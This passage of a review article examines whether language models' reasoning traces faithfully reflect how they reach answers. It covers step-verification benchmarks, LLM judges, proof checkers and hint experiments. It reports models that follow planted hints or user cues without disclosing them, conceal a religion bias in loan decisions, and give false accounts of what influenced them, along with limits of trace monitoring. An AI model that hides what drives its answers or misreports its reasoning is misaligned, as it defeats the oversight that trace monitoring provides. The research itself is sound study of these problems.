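Santano thinks the multiple-choice format may lead models to treat the reasoning as a formality. The flagged transcripts also suggest more ordinary explanations. Gemini's 26% came from questions about which stage of a model's development a given text belongs to. In one clear reversal, the model considered pretraining, moved to evaluation in the last paragraph of its reasoning, and then answered pretraining. But most of Gemini's flags on this set were for perfunctory reasoning, and the reasoning could look thin because Gemini supplied summaries instead of its traces.

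On two of the multiple-choice sets, most of DeepSeek's flags were for absent reasoning. Santano prints one of these transcripts, and its reasoning field is empty. A missing trace is a problem for an auditor, but it doesn't contradict the answer. In another example, gpt-oss considered whether to advise on drilling that might kill alien organisms. Its trace ended with a plan to "do a brief refusal", and the answer was a brief refusal. The scanner still labeled this abandonment because the trace had also mentioned giving general ethical guidance, a judgment that a human reader could easily dispute.

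Outright conflicts between reasoning and answer are therefore probably rarer than the headline rates suggest, although the scanner may also have missed some.

### Human readers and an early benchmark

In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) studied short pronoun puzzles such as "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt", where the model has to say who "she" is. In one response, the model stated that the farmer had brought the dirt, but then inferred from the cleaner's anger that "she" was the cleaner.

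On WinoBias, one of three sets of such puzzles, the rate of self-contradictory reasoning was 48% for Mistral 7B, 28% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for Claude 3 Opus. Each figure comes from only 50 questions. The prompts for these contained no worked examples, and the models answered before they explained. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern when the explanation came first.

Liu and colleagues define self-contradiction broadly, to include correct reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and steps that contradict each other. Trace D would count as self-contradictory under this definition, although it is internally consistent. When they asked GPT-4 to find the self-contradictory cases, it achieved an F1 score of 52.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. People scored 66.7%, so they also often disagreed with the reference labels.

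### FaithCoT-Bench

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had people label individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. They collected over 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled the traces in three rounds. First, each expert separately read the question, trace and answer, then recorded a label and their confidence in it. Under the instructions, the correctness of the answer did not matter, and a trace containing errors could still be faithful. The experts then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.81 and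 0.97 depending on the subject. They reached this agreement after two rounds of discussion, so it is evidence that they came to read traces in the same way, but not that they would have chosen the same labels independently.

Shen and colleagues name two causes of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning (41.66% of unfaithful traces), the model settles on an answer first and then constructs steps to justify it. In a spurious reasoning chain (57.71%), the steps look coherent but lack a causal connection to the question or the answer. The annotators recognised these causes by eight more specific signs. The most common were skipping an essential step (24% of unfaithful traces) and explaining the chosen option at length while neglecting the others (20%).

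The benchmark also records whether each answer was correct, which gives four groups:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace labelled faithful | 605 | 189 |
| Trace labelled unfaithful | 185 | 204 |
| Total | 790 | 393 |
| Share labelled faithful | 77% | 48% |

A trace with a correct answer was much more likely to get the faithful label, but the two properties often came apart. The correlation between them, for two yes-or-no variables, is

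(605 × 204 − 185 × 189) / √(790 × 393 × 794 × 389) ≈ 0.29,

where 794 and 389 are the total numbers of faithful and unfaithful traces. Shen and colleagues describe this as a weak association. They also write that the three groups other than correct and faithful make up "nearly 40%" of all cases. Their own counts give 578 out of 1,183, or 49%, so the two properties diverge more than the text of the paper suggests.

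The labels have changed since then. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the data that Shen and colleagues had released by May 2026. That version has 682 correct and faithful traces, 107 correct and unfaithful, 281 wrong and faithful, and 233 wrong and unfaithful. On these counts, 86% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones have faithful traces, the correlation between correctness and faithfulness rises to about 0.35, and the last three groups make up 48% of the traces. The number of unfaithful traces with correct answers fell from 185 to 107 even though the dataset grew, so the size of this group evidently depends a good deal on how the annotators applied their criteria. This group matters most to someone worried about convincing rationalisations. Angdembay and colleagues also found that the documentation had swapped the codes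 for correct and wrong answers. The error did not affect the labels, and the maintainers corrected it in July 2026.

### How the detection methods performed

Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods with the human labels, although one is random guessing and another only measures how predictable the wording is. Five change the trace or the options and check whether the answer changes. Two track the model's token probabilities. The last two ask a language model either to check each step for errors or to judge whether the whole trace is faithful.

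The judge that assessed the whole trace had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Its scores ranged from 42% to 79%. The step-by-step judge usually scored somewhat lower, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that errors in reasoning are not the same as unfaithfulness. The methods based on probabilities often scored below 50%. Inserting mistakes worked well mainly on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before.

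F1 scores were often lower on traces from GPT-4o mini and Gemini than on those from the two smaller models. On the questions about misconceptions, the whole-trace judge scored 76% for Qwen and about 50% for Gemini. Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. F1 is a poor basis for that inference because it tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful. On algebra, even random guessing scored 41% for Qwen and 10% for GPT-4o mini, and the plausibility of a trace cannot affect a random guess. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was highest for GPT-4o mini on the logic questions.

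### What the labels record

The larger difficulty is finding a standard for all these methods to match. Shen and colleagues had no reference set of faithful traces, so they used "observable signals of unfaithfulness" as practical substitutes. *SIFT* (2026), which proposes another way to detect unfaithful traces, describes how researchers can approximate the truth by asking experts to audit traces or by building cases in which they know that something outside the trace decided the answer.

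The FaithCoT-Bench annotators judged faithfulness from the text alone. They treated skipped steps, unexplained reversals and irrelevant justifications as evidence of unfaithfulness, though most of these are failures of internal consistency or step validity. Such failures may well be symptoms of unfaithfulness, but the benchmark cannot be used as evidence that they are, because the annotators relied on them to assign the label. A finding that inconsistent traces in this dataset tend to be unfaithful would be circular.

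In one published example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. In the trace, the model writes that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and has kept its meaning, and correctly concludes that it never stood for a phrase such as "Cessation Of Motor Activity". The annotators marked the trace as unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". It is hard to see what the trace overturns, and a faithful trace could contain a real reversal anyway. The annotators' reason for another trace is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about the order of events inside the model.

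The same circularity inflates the language-model judges' scores. The prompt that Shen and colleagues print for a faithfulness judge describes the same two causes as the annotators' instructions, and the judge sees much the same text. A high score shows that a model can read traces as the annotators did, which is useful when people would otherwise have to read them. But it is weak evidence that the model or the annotators detected what produced the answer.

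The annotators may also have been influenced by knowing which answers were correct. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that they could see this. The paper measures detection with AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and labelling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.70. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge without the correct answers, scored 0.78. It was worse at telling unfaithful traces from faithful ones when the answer was wrong (0.68) than when it was correct (0.83).

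A test based on deleting steps scored 0.35, meaning that it tended to rank the traces in the opposite order to the annotators. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can do without one of the steps, so the test wrongly gives its trace a low score. That is plausible, but some of the labels may instead be wrong, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right. Shen and colleagues say they intend to check their signals against evidence from inside the models.

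### Coherent stories

A trace made up afterwards need not contain any of these signs, so annotators looking for skipped steps or reversals may not flag it. Angdembay and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem. When they added a hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B and did not mention the hint. They collected 185 such traces from Llama and 70 from Qwen2.5 7B, all of which ended in the correct answer.

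Even here, the label is uncertain. When Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them. So in some of the 185 traces, the model may have ignored the hint and worked out the answer properly on its second attempt. The experiment shows that the answer changed when the hint was present, but not that the model invented every derivation.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested the limits of reading more directly in *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026). They built nine tasks in which the trace is available but the correct label comes from elsewhere, usually from running the model many times. One task is to predict, from the beginning of a trace by Qwen3-32B, whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To find the true answer, they let the model continue from that point 50 times and kept only the cases where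 at least 45 continuations agreed.

GPT-5.2 read these partial traces and did worse than chance when its examples and tuning came from a different kind of question. It nearly always predicted that the reasoning was about to end. Across the nine tasks, language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance. Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which ordinary reading fails, so the results show that reading can fail, but not how often it fails on the things people want to know from a trace.

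A classifier that used only word frequencies did better than GPT-5.2 on average across the seven main tasks, so the text did contain some of the missing information. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and producing those labels required experiments on the model.

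## Evidence from checking each step

Trace D, where two errors cancel, would pass Santano's scanner. To catch them, someone has to notice that 12 × 3 is not 38 and that the voucher was for £6. Researchers get such checks from people who label each step, models trained to score steps, general language models used as judges, and formal proof checkers.

### Human step labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, an influential early set of step labels. Annotators judged the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to harder problems. People with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each of 3,400 solutions. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

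They asked only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. The subtraction in trace B, for example, is valid in the sense used so far, but it starts from a wrong product and gives the wrong total. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling the whole trace up to a given point, since once that stretch contains an error, every longer stretch does too. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count any step derived from a mistake as incorrect, so for them trace B has two incorrect steps. Step accuracies from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

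The labels are also slow to produce and open to dispute. Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Zheng and colleagues had to give their experts reference solutions, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, so their benchmark leaves out the most contentious cases.

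Among the solutions with correct answers, the share containing an invalid step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and, as mentioned earlier, 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These percentages are out of date because the solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. The more informative result is that, for every model, solutions with correct answers contained invalid steps more often on harder problems.

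### Trained process verifiers

A process verifier, which the literature usually calls a process reward model, is a model trained to score each step. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or as rewards in training. Some verifiers learn from human labels, but many learn from labels produced automatically. A language model receives the trace up to step t and finishes it K times. The label is the share of those attempts that reach the reference answer a*:

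score(t) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[aₖ = a*].

This estimates the chance of eventually getting the right answer, which can be high after an invalid step and low after a valid one. Suppose a model has written "12 × 3 = 38". A strong model may notice the mistake on the next line and reach the correct answer, £30, in nine attempts out of ten, which gives the invalid step a score of 0.9. A valid first step in a difficult method might score 0.2 because the model usually goes wrong later. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the same name for models that estimate eventual success and models that judge whether a step is correct.

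Verifiers also transfer poorly to harder problems. Pandit and colleagues tested them on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad-style problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but it scored 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5, which was only prompted to check the steps, scored 69.7. These scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct.

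Traces from reasoning models are also harder to check because they contain abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) use one model to condense the trace into the steps that contribute to the answer, and train another to check the condensed version. They estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in one large training dataset, which its makers had filtered only by final answer, contain flawed reasoning. Checking the condensed version takes less work, but the verifier can't detect a mistake that the summarising model has removed.

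### Language-model judges

A general language model can judge steps without special training, but a correct final answer can make it miss flaws in them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 flawed solutions to maths problems, all ending in the original correct answer. To create the flaws, they removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. The judge models then graded each solution from 0 to 3.

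Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and OpenAI's o1 to 74.8%. When the answer was also wrong, none of the nine models gave full marks to more than 2.6% of solutions. Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people to work on an easier subset, and they solved 81% of the problems and spotted 75% of the flaws behind correct answers.

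According to Sun and colleagues, the judge models often solve the problem themselves and then check whether the solution has the same answer. In four open models, adding one to the final answer reversed between 50% and 87% of the mistaken verdicts. This is good evidence that the final answer affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the correct answer had kept the judges from detecting the original flaw, because changing the answer also adds a new error they could detect.

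Whether some of these count as failures depends on how strict a grader should be. In one circular solution, Jeff has 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but 20 is also described as the number of trucks that, added to twice as many cars, makes 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra read this as the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues classify the response as a forced rationalisation, though a lenient teacher might agree with the model. Deleted steps are also debatable, and people did little better than chance on them. Sun and colleagues' rubric penalises logical leaps, whereas one grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) accepts small gaps that are "trivially fillable".

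Trained verifiers have the same weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 68% of flawed solutions with correct answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that automatic labels are part of the cause. If a step is missing, a strong model can fill the gap and still reach the right answer, so the next step gets a high label.

How closely a model judge agrees with human graders also depends on which model's work is being graded. In *GTBench* (2026), GPT-4o and three human experts graded proofs in graph theory. GPT-4o accepted 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts accepted 81%, but for Mistral Large 3 the figures were 27% and 12%.

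### How small error rates compound

A chain is fully valid only if every step is. If each of n steps is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is valid is

P(all valid) = pⁿ.

With p = 0.98 and n = 30, the chance that every step is valid is about 0.55. On average, 29.4 of the 30 steps are valid, yet 45% of the chains contain at least one invalid step. For 90% of 30-step chains to be fully valid, p would have to be about 0.9965. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is about 37%.

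Independence is a strong assumption. At the opposite extreme, one chain in fifty could be wrong at every step and the rest entirely right, in which case 98% of steps and 98% of chains would be valid. Real errors fall somewhere in between, because an early misunderstanding can invalidate every step that follows.

Pandit and colleagues' data show this clustering, partly because of their rule about steps derived from mistakes. Their annotators marked 58% of all steps correct, and the average solution had about nine steps. If errors were independent, a nine-step solution would be fully correct less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the longest solutions and had the lowest step accuracy of the three models, but 4 of its 72 solutions (nearly 6%) were correct throughout. That is more than independence predicts, but still very low for a model that got over half its steps right.

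Average marks for whole proofs can also hide the difference between a nearly right proof and a complete one. *QEDBENCH* (2026), in which experts graded university-level proofs, reports that models often averaged about 0.88 in analysis, while a smaller share of their proofs met the pass mark of 0.9. A proof with a missing part can still raise the average, even though it does not prove the theorem.

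### Correct answers and unsound solutions on IneqMath

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark designed to measure the gap between finding an answer and justifying it. Medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad helped create its 200 new test problems about inequalities. Each problem asks either for the best possible constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. A program can easily check these answers, unlike full proofs written in ordinary language.

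A simple example shows how a model can find the answer without proving it. What is the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b? Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C cannot be more than 2. A model that stops there and answers 2 is right, and everything it has written is true. But it has not shown that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all the other values of a and b. For that it needs a further step, such as

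(√a − √b)² ≥ 0, and therefore a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

Sheng and colleagues use one language-model judge for the final answer and four for the steps. Each step judge looks for one kind of error: conclusions drawn from a few special cases, logical gaps, rough decimal approximations used in place of exact values, or miscalculations. A solution has to pass all five judges. When they compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions, the first three step judges were right in 91% to 96% of cases, but the calculation judge was right in only 71%. A single judge asked to assess everything at once agreed poorly with people.

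In the original 2025 results, xAI's Grok 3 mini gave the correct answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Averaged over all the models, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% relied on special cases, while only 7% contained a miscalculation. So most of the unsound solutions were incomplete arguments.

Later models narrowed the gap, though unevenly. As of February 2026, the newest results on the IneqMath leaderboard were from August 2025, so the leaderboard did not cover models released after that.

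| Model | Correct answers | Correct and sound | Sound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% | 15.5% | 21% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

Grok 4 had the most correct answers on the leaderboard, but also one of the widest gaps between correct answers and sound solutions. GPT-5 had fewer correct answers but nearly six times as many sound solutions. Ranking by answers alone therefore puts these two models in the wrong order for anyone who needs the proof.

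The judges read the solution that each model submitted. OpenAI does not release the raw traces of o1 or GPT-5, so the results for those models cover only the submitted solutions. The hidden trace might contain a justification missing from the solution, or it might contain the same gap.

### Why another comparison found few such cases

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reported almost the opposite for ordinary mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with reference solutions, and very rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning or a wrong answer with valid reasoning.

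The results differed when models had to judge which of two responses was better and explain why. The rate of correct choices with flawed explanations was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In one example, a model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the right one because of its structure but called both factually correct, overlooking what the human reviewer considered inaccuracies in the other.

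Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of possible answers. A model that has no good reason for preferring either response will still choose the better one about half the time, but a random number will almost never solve an algebra problem. To see how much this matters, let v be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and assume that all of those reach the correct answer. Let g be the chance that an attempt with invalid reasoning also reaches it. The share of correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning is then

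(1 − v)g / [v + (1 − v)g].

If v is 0.6 and g is 0.5, as in a choice between two responses, 25% of correct answers have invalid reasoning behind them. If g is 0.01, the share falls below 1%. Harder problems lower v, which raises the share. With v at 0.1 and g at 0.5, it is 82%.

IneqMath fits this account mainly because checking a few special cases often reveals the constant a question asks for, which makes g high. Its multiple-choice format matters less. The relation questions have six options, so pure guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, but Grok 3 mini's gap was slightly wider on the questions about constants, which have no options (72.9% against 4.2%). Of all Grok 3 mini's solutions that failed at least one judge, about 70% still had the correct answer.

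How strictly steps are graded explains another part of the difference. When a question requires only a number, a grader may accept a short derivation that would fail as a proof. IneqMath explicitly requires rigorous steps, and any one of its four step judges can reject a solution. Wang and colleagues' pairwise test scores explanations by their similarity to a human reviewer's critique. A model can fail by making a true but minor criticism, or by giving a good reason that the reviewer didn't mention. The 26% to 44% figures are therefore not rates of invalid steps in the usual sense.

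The low figure for MATH-500 may also be too low. Experts in Zheng and colleagues' study found an invalid step behind 18.8% of correct answers to MATH problems. The solutions they checked came from older models, which probably explains much of the difference. But Wang and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such judges miss flaws when the answer is right. The reference solutions should have helped the model find flaws, though nobody has tested how much.

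### When every step passes

Conversely, Zheng and colleagues' experts occasionally found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and the benchmark excludes those solutions. In general, checking individual steps can miss a mistake in setting up the problem or extracting the answer.

On the pen question, a model making a setup error might write "12 × 3 = 36. Answer: 36." The multiplication is correct and the answer matches it, but the model has not subtracted the voucher. A checker that looks only at the written calculations will find nothing wrong. Trace E goes wrong at the end, reaching 30 and then giving the answer as 32. If the software that collects the answers picks up the wrong number from the text, the model may not have made a mistake.

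These cases also test an assumption in Emadi's theory, which treats the final result as the product of the step results:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each term is 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the model forgets the voucher, its only calculation scores 1 and the result is 0. In trace D, both calculations score 0 and the answer is correct. The equation describes a proof well, since one bad step ruins it, but it is a poor guide to whether a trace ends in the right number.

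A step can also be valid and contribute nothing. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, added more than 20,000 such steps to solutions of GSM8K problems. Some repeated or paraphrased an earlier step, some split a simple calculation into tiny parts, and others were circular or irrelevant. The process verifiers they tested largely failed to penalise these steps. This is reasonable for a tool meant to detect errors, but a problem for anyone who treats its score as a measure of good reasoning. For example, half the calculations in trace B are valid. Restating the price of a pen eight times would raise that share to 90% without changing the answer of £32.

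Lee and Yu treat circular reasoning as a harmless addition, while Sun and colleagues treat it as a flaw. Both are right about their own examples, because Lee and Yu added a circular step to a complete derivation, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced the derivation with circular text. A verifier therefore has to check what the other steps establish to tell whether a circular step is redundant or leaves a gap in the argument.

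Lee and Yu also shortened ordinary traces by deleting or merging steps that seemed to add little. This cut their length by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy when the model answered again from the shortened traces. Much of the text was evidently not needed to reach the answer, although the model may still have used it the first time.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes most of the judgement from checking a proof. It takes a statement and proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules. It rejects a proof with even a single gap, and a correct final answer cannot make up for that gap.

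This is a demanding standard. The IneqMath project translated its problems into Lean and tested specialised theorem-proving models on them. The best one, Goedel-Prover-SFT, solved 14.0% of the problems within 32 attempts each. On *FormalProofBench* (March 2026), which covers graduate-level mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5%. Both tests predate the strongest current models.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. For instance, the pen calculation becomes "12 * 3 - 6 = 30", which Lean can verify. If the translator forgets the voucher and writes "12 * 3 = 36", Lean will verify that too. Setup errors can therefore go undetected even in Lean, but only in the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

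Once the statement is right, an accepted proof is valid, but it doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have worked it out, remembered it from its training data or tried many variations until Lean accepted one. If it succeeded on the thirty-second attempt, the proof contains no record of the other thirty-one. The model that copied its friend's £30 could submit the same line of Lean as the model that calculated it, and the checker would accept both.

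## Evidence from changing the question

Changing the question can distinguish a model that copied the friend's figure of £30 from one that did the sum. If changing the friend's figure to £32 also changes the answer to £32, but the trace shows the answer as the result of a multiplication and doesn't mention the friend, the trace has left out an influence on the answer.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this experiment in 2023. They found that cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' answers while the traces gave other reasons. Most later versions follow the same steps:

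1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint. The share of traces that do is the faithfulness score.

Step 3 matters because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to disclose. The hints vary. Some put the answer in fake metadata. One hint in *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of twelve models, adds no text and only reorders the options so that the target always comes first.

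In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* summarises the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on hard maths and coding problems raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

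Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints in under 2% of traces. Anthropic illustrates the result with a question about which of four things increases cancer risk. The right answer is obesity, but the hint points to fish, and the model writes a long case for fish. If that case leads to the answer "fish", the trace is internally consistent and Santano's scanner would pass it. A step checker with medical knowledge might flag the claims about fish. If the hint had pointed to obesity, the checker might have found nothing wrong, even though the trace would still have omitted the cause of the answer.

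These figures are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of the rates for current ones. Anthropic also notes that the questions were not hard enough for the models to need a written trace.

### Hints in newer models

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found that newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. They tested eleven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They added a hint pointing to a wrong option, measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. For simple hints that stated the answer, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These are shares of all responses, not just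 those that followed the hint, so they are not comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%.

Results differed when the model had to work out the hint. One such complex hint numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. For every model, the rate of following complex hints without mentioning them stayed within about 5 points of the no-hint rate. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that the models may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or less inclined to follow hints that took effort. In a further experiment, models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently.

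METR had reduced that ambiguity in 2025 by making models use the clues. It chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, supplied a clue to the answer, and wrote a prompt that pushed the model to use it. A correct answer then almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither decoded the clue in writing nor mentioned using it.

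That result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace multiplies 8 by 2, citing something seen in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. It passes the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The prompt that pushed models to use the clues may also have made them more willing to discuss the clues.

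A model's use of a clue could be detected even when its trace did not mention the clue. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the model's response but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. The task was probably easier than it sounds, because the problems were beyond the models' ability and the traces were unlikely to contain a sound derivation.

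Outside a test, a cue is more likely to be a fact about the user than a leaked answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The questions came with signs of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The preference was either summarized plainly or had to be inferred from raw material.

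A trace counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because a model can mention a user's politics and then argue for the matching side without connecting the two. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded such a decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Plain summaries also led to more recorded decisions than raw material did. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points.

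But some of the matching answers may be coincidences. Each question had two possible preferences, and the answers matched the user's in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. If a model would have taken that side anyway, there is no decision for its trace to record. Gema and colleagues left out cases in which a model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If cues from tools had less influence, a larger share of the matches would be coincidences, and the share with a recorded decision would fall even if the traces were just as faithful.

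The rates also depend on which classifier judges the traces. A second judge model gave higher rates for all 15 models but reproduced the main findings. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that three classifiers disagreed about the same traces.

### Asking the model what influenced it

When a trace omits a hint, researchers can ask the model whether it noticed one. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, did this with eleven models in December 2025. Only 20.7% of the traces mentioned the hint, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said they had 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them.

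The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. The hint was also still in the conversation when the follow-up question arrived, so a model could have found it then. Even a model that noticed the hint before answering may not have used it.

Mehta also instructed the models to look for hints and report them. Every trace then mentioned the hint, but when a question contained no hint, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. Some of these false positives may come from the scoring method, which searched for keywords including "hint" and "metadata" and so would count "I see no hints" as a report.

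Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked a more open question and got much less candid answers. They requested lists on which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a reason to omit that item into the model's reasoning trace, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The item usually disappeared from the list, and they asked the model why.

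When the trace contained the hateful reason, Qwen3-8B gave it as the cause in 1.0% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. The other replies gave different explanations, such as aiming for a diversity of fields. With milder reasons, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%.

This experiment differs from a hint test because the trace included the cause and the later explanation left it out. The result is a good reason not to settle a disputed hint test by asking the model, but it is not evidence that traces omit causes. It is also compatible with Mehta's result, since Mehta's follow-up specified what to look for and the question from Hao and colleagues did not.

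### Changing one detail of a realistic case

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the ordinary contents of a prompt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) avoided hints by making two versions of a loan application, a CV or a university application that differed in one detail. They looked for details that, when changed, flipped decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and that the traces cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

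One such detail was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

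The comparison shows that religion affected decisions overall, but not which particular decisions it changed, so it still does not identify which traces are unfaithful. The model answered each version only once, and some decisions would have flipped on a second run of the same application.

### The reversed-question test

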